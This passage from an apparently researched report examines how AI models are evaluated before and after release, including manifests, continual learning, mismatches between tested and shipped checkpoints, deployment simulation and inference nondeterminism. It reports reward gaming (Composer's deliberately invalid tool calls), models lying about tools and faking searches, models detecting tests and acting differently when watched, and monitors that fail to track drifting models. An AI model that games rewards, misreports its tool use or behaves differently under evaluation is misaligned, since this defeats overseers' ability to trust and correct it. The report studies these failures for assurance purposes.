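The first two entries depend on the provider, because a customer cannot hash weights it does not hold. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes that the provider issue a certificate tying the model's name to a versioned endpoint. The company can then hash the manifest and attach its test results to that hash. *AgentHub* (2025), a prototype registry for agents, similarly binds each piece of evidence to one version of an agent's manifest. When any entry in the manifest changes, its hash changes too, and someone has to decide which old results still apply.

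Using the right-hand column means making that decision in advance. Gertler and colleagues define a change as material if it alters any component of the harness, the model paired with it, or the ability to keep and reverse changes. This is a good rule for deciding what to log, but it would trigger full testing almost constantly, since some of the harnesses that Ben Sghaier and colleagues studied had as many as 18 releases a week. The number of test runs also grows quickly with the number of combinations. *When Agents Fail* (2026) scheduled 35,472 attempts to compare three models in four harnesses on six benchmarks. Testing every version is feasible for a small product, though. *Sports Agent* (2026) used one fixed test set to test 30 successive versions of a system that answers questions about sports data. The score rose from 78.2 to 89.0, and the tests caught setbacks along the way that would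 otherwise have shipped unnoticed.

The level of testing should depend on which part changed, not on how risky the change looks to the engineer making it. Anthropic's caching change was supposed to be a minor efficiency improvement, but it altered context management, which is one of the two areas where Ben Sghaier and colleagues most often found changes associated with worse quality in Qwen Code.

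All three of Anthropic's changes would have altered a manifest like this one: the effort entry on March 4, the harness hash on March 26 and the prompt hash on April 16. Investigators could have compared those dates with the dates of the complaints. The manifest would not have shown which changes did harm, and the tests it triggered might have missed the effect of the length limit again. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times out of five. The number of tasks needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a 3-point drop would take about 1,200 tasks.

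Parts of this already exist. *Early Adoption, Use, and Maintenance of the Agent Package Manager* (2026) studies a tool that writes a lockfile with the version of each installed agent resource and, where possible, its hash, but developers can still keep instruction files outside it. If an agent edits its own instructions or permissions, the manifest describes only how the session began. Gertler and colleagues propose recording the configuration at the start and end of each run and logging every material change in between, somewhere the agent cannot write. According to their reading of its documentation, Claude Code does not produce such a record by itself, though its session logs allow a partial reconstruction.

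## The case for letting models change under continuous evaluation

A manifest can keep a deployed configuration exactly as evaluators tested it, but the conditions in which people use it change. On the third view, this is also a safety problem, because a frozen model's knowledge goes out of date, its known flaws last until the next release, and attackers keep finding new ways around its defenses. Assurance should therefore, on this view, apply to how a model changes (what it may learn from, which tests each update must pass, and who can stop it), much as medical device regulators already approve some plans for change in advance.

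### How frozen models go stale

Facts are the simplest case. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared Wikipedia snapshots from November 2025 to February 2026 to find facts that had changed, then tried several ways of teaching them to a small model, Qwen3-8B. It also tested the model on facts that had stayed the same, to catch methods that damaged old knowledge. Online reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers as it produces them, handled the changes best, though it was sensitive to noisy rewards.

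A product with web search may not need new weights for this, because it can look up current facts. Skills are harder to supply from outside the weights. In the same study, one method that rewrites the prompt raised performance on financial questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain after adapting to biology.

*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studies a case outside language models. Bosch's maintenance data cover 25 product configurations over five years, and a prediction model has to learn new configurations without getting worse at the old ones. Continual learning methods reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives. Those alternatives included fine-tuning and online learning, which also change the model, so the result is good evidence that the method of updating matters but weaker evidence about how a frozen model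 would have compared.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed make a general case for letting models change in the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations need continuous updating. They have founded a company to build agents that learn this way. If the hypothesis is right, better training before release will not remove the need for updates afterward. The hypothesis does not settle whether someone can test each update before users receive it.

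A developer can often patch a known flaw in a frozen model at once with a filter or a line in the system prompt, but a fix to the weights has to wait for a new version, which customers may be slow to adopt. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. 47% said their company had replaced the model in a production system within the past year. Of these, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% said more than a month. Smaller, more frequent updates might spread out that work, but they might also break applications without warning, since the survey suggests that many applications depend on the behavior of one particular model.

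### What the NIST proof establishes

On June 9, 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, announced a mathematical proof that it said supports a "continuous-monitor-and-update" security model for AI. The proof is by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist there, and the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published it that May. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers "checkers", a broad term for the guardrails that enforce a policy on what an AI system may do. The argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

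1. Pick a large number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n".
2. There are only finitely many programs of length n or less. There are infinitely many prohibited prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text. So the statement is true of infinitely many prohibited prompts.
3. Suppose a checker could verify the statement for some prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepted a proof.
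4. That program needs some fixed code plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. For an n of one million, that is only 20 bits. Once n is large enough, the program is shorter than n, yet it outputs a prompt that no program so short can output. This is a contradiction.

So for large n, a checker can never verify the statement, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts. But the statement is about how long a program must be to produce a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. Vassilev concludes that any policy will miss some adversarial prompts, but this does not follow from the proof, because a filter can block a prompt without determining the shortest program that prints it. A filter that blocked everything would be perfectly robust but useless, so a theorem ruling out robust guardrails would have to require that the system remain useful.

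The practical conclusion has better support from experience. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents had a nearly perfect success rate. He recommends searching for new adversarial prompts and updating the policy to cover them. The third element, from NIST's announcement, is to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have, because each updated set of guardrails will have gaps.

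None of this requires the weights to change after deployment, since a developer can run red teams, update filters and limit an agent's permissions while the weights stay fixed. Vassilev counts alignment tuning, which does alter weights, among the guardrails, but the paper does not discuss models that learn from their users. The announcement therefore supports the third view's claim about defenses but has little bearing on its claim about weights.

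Theory of this kind does not favor changing models either. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that if a system is allowed to evolve, the same obstacle applies to verifying that its modifications preserve safety. Such results usually rule out a method that works for every possible program, so it may still be possible to verify a particular update.

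### Testing where a model could go

Pacchiardi and colleagues expect more models to learn while deployed, though they do not argue that models should. They propose evaluating the trajectories of such models, the paths along which their behavior changes with experience.

A system's state z, which includes its memories and weights, is too large to evaluate directly and differs in kind from one system to another. A behavioral profile, b(s,t), therefore describes the system at turn t of session s. The profile covers capabilities, such as how far ahead the system can plan, and propensities, such as how often it refuses. Psychologists similarly describe a person by a few stable traits instead of a complete life history. The profile leaves out things that can matter a great deal in one situation but are not general traits, such as a memorized password or permission to send email.

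Before release, evaluators would run many copies of the system through long series of sessions in a sandbox, or controlled environment. Some inputs would be scripted. Others would come from simulated users who react to the answers, because a real user may argue with a refusal, and the system may learn from the argument. Agents that choose their own next step would need the freedom to do so. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause each copy's learning, measure its profile, and then let it continue.

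Evaluators could simulate six months of work for 200 copies of CodeBot, the invented coding assistant, and regularly test whether each copy still refused to write malware. If every copy kept refusing, the 3/n formula for clean tests would give an upper bound of 1.5% on the share of such six-month histories that go wrong. Each history counts as a single trial, so a bound of 0.1% would require 3,000 clean histories.

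The same histories would provide training data for a predictive monitor. Each history yields examples consisting of a state, the interactions that followed, and the profile that evaluators measured afterward, and the monitor would learn to predict the profile from the other two. After release, it might warn that one customer's CodeBot is likely to stop refusing malware requests within 20 sessions, early enough for the developer to pause its learning. It would also have to report its uncertainty. The paper builds neither a sandbox nor a monitor. It cites as precedent a statistical model that predicts how the behavior of a language model with fixed weights shifts as evidence accumulates in its context.

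One could object that developers already do this when they fine-tune a model before release to see what it might become. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that the aim is similar, but reply that current practice ignores information about the particular deployment. This distinction is fair, but useful mainly to developers who know roughly who their users will be.

### Why a forecast might fail

Predictive monitors work only if similar states and similar experiences lead to similar behavior. In a chaotic system they don't. A small difference δ₀ between two copies grows with time t roughly as

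δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

where λ is a positive number called the Lyapunov exponent. If the difference doubles every session, measuring the initial state a thousand times more precisely makes the forecast useful for only about ten more sessions. Weather forecasters face this problem even though they understand the governing equations well.

The sandbox can also miss dangerous behavior because a system may have several attractors, which are regions of its state space toward which nearby paths converge. All 200 copies of CodeBot could settle into safe behavior while some rare sequence of requests leads to a dangerous pattern that none of them came near. Testing more copies cannot rule this out, however many behave safely. An attacker can search for that sequence, and the bad behavior may last long after the attack ends.

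Pacchiardi and colleagues do not know how common these problems are in AI systems. They respond to the objection that no general-purpose learning system could avoid them by saying that only experiments can settle the matter. They want evaluators to start with today's in-context learning and memory features. This is a good reason to do the research, but a developer who already wants to release a learning system needs evidence about that system.

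Proponents also suggest designing systems that are easier to predict. One option is a contractive update rule, which multiplies any difference between two copies by a fixed factor k, less than 1, at each step if both have the same experience. If different experiences add at most c per step, the gap between copies that started identical never exceeds c/(1 − k). With k = 0.9, that limit is ten times what one step can add. The drawback is that the effects of past experience fade at the same rate, including those of safety training unless the rule keeps pulling the system back toward them.

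Developers could also stop a system from accumulating experience beyond the period over which forecasts are reliable, or pause or reverse its learning when monitoring can no longer track it. Both options reintroduce some freezing of the weights. A system that learns for a while, stops for evaluation and then continues is already close to a rapid series of releases.

### Products that retrain on live use

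Cursor, the programming tool that makes Composer, provides the best-documented examples. It became Grok Build at the end of November 2026, as Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they trained it on whether users accepted its suggestions. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

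0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent unless p is above 25%.

This training method needs data from the current version of the model, so the cycles are short. Releasing a Tab checkpoint and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours, and the post describes no safety evaluation in between. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the benefit was in fewer unwanted interruptions.

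Composer can do much more than Tab, and Cursor checks it more carefully. Cursor's account of the five-hour cycle dates from March 2026, according to Daily Dose of DS, a data science publication. Cursor's tests before each release include CursorBench, which its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as the company's own benchmark of real-world software engineering. Jackson and colleagues report that in live comparisons for Composer 1.5, edits remaining in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and latency fell by 10.3%. They give no margins of error, and these figures measure usefulness and speed, not safety.

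The post also argues that live training makes cheating harder to hide, because real users notice when their work doesn't get done. Composer once learned to make deliberately invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training process discarded those cases instead of penalizing them. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures, and it treats each attempt to game the reward as a bug report. Relying on users to notice problems works for failures they dislike, but it would not catch CodeBot's eroding refusals, because the users who asked for malware would be satisfied.

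A startup called Trajectory offers other companies a similar service. *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup* reports that its models update once a week and stay static in between, and that the company eventually wants daily updates. AI Engineer's *Trajectory* says updates must pass each customer's own evaluations and approval process before they reach production. Baseten, which hosts the models, then splits live traffic between the old and new versions and promotes the new one only if the data support the change.

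Composer and Trajectory's models learn from use, but each update produces a fixed checkpoint that someone can test before it replaces the old one, so for assurance purposes they are rapid discrete releases. Tab also has fixed checkpoints, although Cursor describes live use as the main test. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test after every update when a general-purpose system learns separately for each user. Cursor can test every update because many users share one model. It is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, which would multiply the number of models to test.

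Products announced in November 2026 also change in distinct steps. *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a startup whose software proposes new instructions, tools or models for a company's workflows, and a human reviews each proposal. These are mostly changes to the configuration around a model. Microsoft's Foundry platform can also change the weights, by applying reinforcement learning to a customer's data. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models* (Dotson, 2026) reports that each improvement becomes the baseline for the next.

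Comparing each update only with the previous version can hide gradual decline. If a safety test tolerates a half-point drop each time, 20 updates could lower the score by ten points without any of them failing. Developers can prevent this by also comparing every update with the last version that received a full evaluation, but they have to keep that checkpoint and set a limit on the total change.

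### Monitors and tests that lag behind the model

Defenders of frozen weights object that a monitor calibrated on the released model may not work well on later versions. Pacchiardi and colleagues also warn that a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning could raise false alarms about requests the model has since learned to handle, and miss new kinds of failure as the reasoning changes. They propose combining predictive monitors with filters for things that learning does not affect, such as toxic language.

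The filters are a good answer as far as they go, because a toxic sentence is toxic whichever version of the model wrote it. Predictive monitors are a weaker answer because they learn from sandbox histories. They are least reliable when a system has drifted beyond anything in the sandbox, which is also when a warning would be most valuable. With discrete updates, a developer could recalibrate the monitor on each new checkpoint before release, but at Cursor this would have to fit into the same five hours as the other work.

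The other objection is that a changing model learns from its tests. Developers can easily avoid this by suspending learning, testing a copy and then discarding it. Outside evaluators who use the ordinary product can't do this, so the developer would have to give them a frozen copy or keep their conversations out of the training data. Either way, a reliable test of a changing model needs weights that stay fixed throughout the test.

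A test can be unrealistic even when learning is suspended. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says that a model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and that it tries tricks in the fake one to earn more reward. A sandbox of simulated users may therefore produce histories that real users would not. Testing on live traffic avoids this problem, but users then encounter the failures first, and a comparison lasting a few hours will detect only the common ones. When it announced Composer 2.5, Cursor also acknowledged that existing benchmarks capture communication style and effort calibration poorly, even though both matter to users.

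## Whether the tested version is the released one and how well tests predict its behavior

The argument for fixed weights depends on the developer releasing the same model that evaluators tested. The two are often close, but testing and training overlap in the weeks before a release, so evaluators may get an earlier checkpoint, a version without safeguards, or only a few days with the model. Even if the two are identical, it is uncertain how well the test results predict the behavior users will see.

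### Why evaluators test a different version

The most informative tests tend to be slow. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report, automated benchmarks run quickly but often give limited insight, while expert red teaming and studies of how much a model helps people need human participants and more time. A developer who waited for the final checkpoint to start these tests would have to delay the model's release until they finished. *Reminder AI safety is also a behavioral economics problem*, a forum post from December 2024, says that companies chose whether to test, and that researchers are less careful with tests they dislike running.

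Developers also have good reasons to test early. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that someone could steal a powerful model's weights, or staff could misuse the model, before the public gets access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, therefore wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It thinks testing before public release is probably necessary but not enough.

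Evaluators may also ask for a "helpful-only" version, which is trained to do what users request but not to refuse, because refusals can hide capability. A low score on a biology test might mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that it declined to answer, or that it deliberately underperformed. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to find out which.

Whether such a test says anything about the release depends on what it measures. Let c(M) be the highest success rate that a skilled user could get from model M on some dangerous task. If the release is the helpful-only version plus safeguards, then

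c(release) ≤ c(helpful-only)

because the safeguards only take help away. If good testers cannot get dangerous help from the helpful-only version, users probably cannot get it from the release. The testers have to come close to the best possible result, though, and the developer must not add capability afterward.

An earlier checkpoint often fails the second condition because further training usually makes a model more capable. Its score is then closer to a lower bound on the released model's capability. If an early checkpoint succeeds at a dangerous task, that is still a serious warning about the release. A failure is reassuring only if the score was so far below the danger level that the remaining training could not plausibly raise it to that level.

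No such inequality holds for refusals, tone or honesty, which late training can change in either direction. A helpful-only version has no trained refusals to test, and an early checkpoint may refuse different things from the final one. Tests can also miss problems when they are run on the right version. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that had passed its tests.

### Documented mismatches

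The best-known dispute concerns OpenAI's o1. The *o1 System Card* (2024) described its safety results as applying to the "full family" of o1 models and reported that the US and UK safety institutes had tested "a version" of o1. Readers could not tell from either phrase which checkpoint was meant.

Some of the dangerous-capability scores in OpenAI's system card for o1 were lower than people expected. Zvi's blog post *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* quotes Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who said the company had run those tests on an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well. When asked why OpenAI had not tested the current version, Roon replied that progress was so rapid that the company had to write more system cards, and that the tests were meant to certify that models were not dangerous, not to show off their abilities. Zvi objects that the card described a substantially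 worse model under the released model's name. METR has also said that it tested an earlier checkpoint of o1.

A web version of the card is more specific, listing two tested checkpoints, "o1-near-final-checkpoint" and "o1-dec5-release". OpenAI says later releases have the same base model as the near-final checkpoint, with small post-training improvements in following formats and instructions. It judges that the earlier results for dangerous capabilities still apply.

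That judgment may well be right, but Roon's defense has the logic backward. Certifying that a model is not dangerous requires an upper bound on its capabilities, and a checkpoint that follows instructions poorly may fail a long task because of flaws that the next round of training fixes. OpenAI could have settled much of the dispute by rerunning the automated tests on the released weights, even if it had no time to repeat the expert tests.

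A clearer mismatch occurred in April 2025, when Meta entered a variant of Llama 4 on a public leaderboard. Gizmotechguru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) reports that Meta admitted promoting scores for a version that differed from the one it gave developers. The same article reports that the research group Epoch tested OpenAI's o3 on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and got a score that matched only the lower of OpenAI's published figures. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more computation or a different set of problems (180 instead of 290), none of which would require different weights.

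Later documents disclose the problem more openly but don't remove it. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, lists a near-final checkpoint among the versions tested. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* warned that performance in production might vary slightly with system updates, the system prompt and "final parameters", which means the released weights might differ from the tested ones.

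Outside evaluators may have very little time to test a model. METR had only about ten days with o1-preview. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the evaluator Apollo Research received an early checkpoint on January 24, 2026, and another two days later. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, but the model's outputs identified the situation as a test so often that Apollo did not think the results provided much evidence. Naming the tested checkpoint helps readers judge such a result, although they would still need to know that the same checkpoint is deployed, and a hosting provider can serve altered weights.

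### Forecasting behavior from earlier conversations

Even when evaluators test the version that will be released, they need prompts that resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take such prompts from conversations with the previous model.

Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 three questions in one conversation, and researchers randomly sample the second. They delete everything after that question and have GPT-5.4 write the next reply. They do the same for a large random sample of conversations, with identifying details removed. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking. For the known kinds, a grader model with a fixed prompt labels each reply, and the share it flags becomes the forecast. After GPT-5.4 is released, the researchers apply the same grader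 to its replies to real users and compare the two rates.

The study uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It covers only users who let OpenAI use their data for improving models, and leaves out business customers, API and coding traffic, and conversations with attached files. The team tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. A selection of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies, shows how much the quality of the forecasts varied:

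| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

GPT-5.4 misreported or invented tool results three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted this increase almost exactly. A forecast that assumed no change between the models would have missed the increase, but it was more accurate than the simulation for harassment and fabricated facts.

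The same was true overall. The team had preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would predict better than repeating the previous model's rates. Simulation had the lower error in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average error was no lower (p = 0.66). It had the lower error in 8 of the 11 categories where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less. Simulation is thus most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast.

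Simulation did better than Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI test set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, 13 rates of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and Challenging Prompts 7. Over all 60 forecasts, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehavior are over 100 times as common as others, so forecasts can correlate strongly with outcomes even if many are wrong by a factor of two or three.

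OpenAI registered its first forecasts on March 6, before GPT-5.4 came out, and these did not significantly beat either baseline. The team then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published figures include later corrections. With these, simulation beats Challenging Prompts at p = 0.047, a result that Williams and colleagues say nobody should treat as confirmatory.

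### Where the simulation falls short

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. The same behavior also provides the best evidence for the audit. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team found in hindsight that an audit of simulated replies would have caught it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one behavior, and a fairly common one.

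Rare failures are much harder to forecast. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Old conversations also don't show how people will use abilities the old model lacked. Because the method normally generates only one reply, it can miss problems that develop as the user and the new model respond to each other. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

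Simulation is even harder when the model uses tools, since a single coding session can involve hundreds of tool calls. Running an unreleased model on live systems would risk the harm the test is meant to predict, so the researchers used another model to generate plausible tool responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. In a test on coding sessions by OpenAI staff, a judge model was shown pairs of sessions and asked to pick the real one. With basic simulation, it picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. With the additional material, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The judge was based on GPT-5.4, so a stronger model might still tell them apart.

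Outside evaluators can't see OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. That is surprisingly good for conversations with models as old as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The evaluators would still need access to the candidate model before its release.

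### Why the candidate has to stay the same

Checking a forecast against the outcome works only if both concern the same model. Write r(X→Y) for the misbehavior rate when model X answers conversations taken from model Y, and r(X) for the rate when X is in use. For GPT-5.4, the total error splits into two factors:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

Prediction errors can come from using old conversations and from differences between the simulation and the live service. One can make the prediction too high while the other makes it too low, so that they partly cancel. Williams and colleagues found that differences between the simulation and the live service caused the largest errors. If the simulation had reproduced the live service perfectly, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. They suspect that the main cause was a sampling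 pipeline that differed from the one in production, and they have since fixed it.

They could trace the error this way because "5.4" meant the same weights in every term. If the model had instead learned from its users and become X′, the live rate would be r(X′), and the equation would need a third factor, r(X) / r(X′). The developer could measure that factor only by still serving the original checkpoint, X, to a small group of users, which means freezing the weights for them. Without that comparison, the team could not tell whether a 21-fold miss came from a bad simulation or a changed model.

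A model's misbehavior rate in deployment can still change while its weights stay fixed. For the typical category of misbehavior, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than it changed between successive models. Users' requests changed from week to week, and OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments. The team suspects its forecasts would have been more accurate if it had used only the most recent conversations.

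### When a prompt looks like a test

Identical weights can produce different behavior when the prompt resembles an evaluation. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) summarizes a December report on this by the news site The Decoder. In earlier work, OpenAI found that o3 and newer models came to reason more about the test situation during reinforcement learning aimed at capability. Besides testing, OpenAI monitors models during training and internal use.

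In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

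Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for raised or lowered its score substantially, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. Evaluators therefore cannot simply lower every safety score by a standard amount.

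The usual statistics on how often models recognize tests don't provide a way to correct test results for that awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behavior. According to the trade outlet Forkast, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The newer model may have noticed fewer tests or noticed them without saying so.

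Realistic prompts are a more promising remedy. In the OpenAI simulation study, a detector based on GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9% of traditional test runs as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Simulated conversations were much closer to real ones on this and two other measures of awareness, differing by at most a factor of 2.6.

### Short release cycles

A test result applies to fewer users once the tested model has a successor. GPT-5 was the newest model in its series for about three months, and GPT-5.1 for about four weeks. In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis counted Gemini 4 Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. A new model does not always replace the last one, and customers may be able to keep using a pinned version, but people who use the default can switch to the new model before anyone has finished studying the old one.

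For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues measured behavior from the 7th to the 21st day after release. If models were replaced every two weeks, the next one would arrive in the middle of that period. Comparing the forecasts with the measured behavior would still show whether the forecasting method worked, but too late to guide most decisions about the model itself.

Developers under this pressure can run fewer tests on each model or reuse old results, as OpenAI did with o1's near-final checkpoint. Reuse is reasonable when someone has confirmed that the change is small, though small changes can add up over many releases.

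Frequent releases make ordinary misbehavior easier to forecast, because the conversations available for the forecast are more recent and each model may differ less from the last. They don't make expert testing faster, since a red team checking whether a model will help with biological weapons may need as long to examine a minor update as a major one.

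## Whether a result obtained with fixed weights can be reproduced

An evaluator who runs the same test twice on the same weights will usually get different text the second time, and often a slightly different score. How much this matters depends on what the evaluator needs to reproduce.

The strictest form of reproduction is getting the same tokens again. A programmer chasing a bug wants this, because a fault that appears in one run out of twenty is hard to trace. An auditor checking that a logged answer came from a particular model may want it too, though *DiFR* (2025) describes a way to verify a model's outputs despite small numerical differences. For other purposes, such as rechecking a published refusal rate, the same distribution is enough, meaning that individual answers may differ but each possible answer keeps its probability. Someone comparing two versions of a model mainly needs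 a repeated evaluation to support the same conclusion, for example that the new version is better. This can happen even if hardly any of the answers match. If the samples are small, though, two runs can lead to different conclusions even when the distribution is the same.

Engineers sometimes require identical logits, which is a stricter standard than identical tokens because two runs can produce the same tokens from different logits. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call a serving system deterministic if, with the model and deployment fixed, the same prompt and initial sampler state always produce bitwise identical logits.

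### Why temperature zero does not fix the text

Temperature zero means greedy decoding, which ought to give the same text every time from the same weights and prompt. It often doesn't, and the reason begins with rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The order of a sum can therefore change its result, as in an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*:

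(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. If the computer adds 0.1 to a number that large, rounding removes the 0.1, and subtracting the large number then gives 0. If the large numbers cancel first, the result is 0.1.

A language model adds up long lists of numbers in every layer, and the order of addition depends on how many requests the server is handling together. Servers group requests from different users into batches to make better use of the hardware. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates how batch size changes the order with a row of four numbers on a chip with two processing units. If the row is alone in its batch, the two units share it and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch has four rows, each unit handles whole rows, and the sum becomes ((a + b) + c) + d. The two results can differ in their last digits.

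The same request can get different answers because the batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can neither see nor control. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, shows that for language models the variation mostly does not come from the chip's many cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation. Repeating one matrix multiplication on a GPU gives identical bits every time, and a server that received exactly the same requests in the same batches would give the same answers. But each user sends only one of those requests, so to that user the answers seem to vary at random.

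Most rounding differences have no visible effect. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), they matter when two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, because a tiny change can reverse their order. The rest of the answer can then change too.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab measured how often this happens. It gave Qwen3-235B-A22B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Most of the variety must have come later, because only 8 answers split from the rest at that point.

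The company then replaced the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, with batch-invariant ones, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers were identical. The experiment used only one prompt, but it is hard to think of another explanation for going from 80 different answers to one. The fix made the software slower. In a separate test with the much smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the batch-invariant kernels, or 42 seconds after the company improved the attention kernel.

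### Expert routing

Qwen3-235B-A22B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If two experts are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can send the token to a different expert and so change the computation. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids this by using only integers, whose sum is the same in any order. Near-ties also matter in training. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) found that spreading the same training run across the hardware differently changed most routing decisions, though the resulting models were equally good.

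Some systems also limit how many tokens an expert can process at once. *DiFR* explains that the experts used for one user's token can then depend on what other users are sending at the same time. Batch-invariant kernels cannot remove this dependence, because it would exist even with exact arithmetic.

It is unclear how much expert routing adds to variation in outputs in practice. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) varied the batch around a prompt and got one or two distinct answers from dense models, which have no experts, and two to four from mixture-of-experts models. The models also differed in size and family, and the study did not record which experts were used. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the dense Llama-3.1-70B. A change in server load altered Qwen's text on more problems than Llama's, but Llama failed more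 of the tests that compared results bit by bit.

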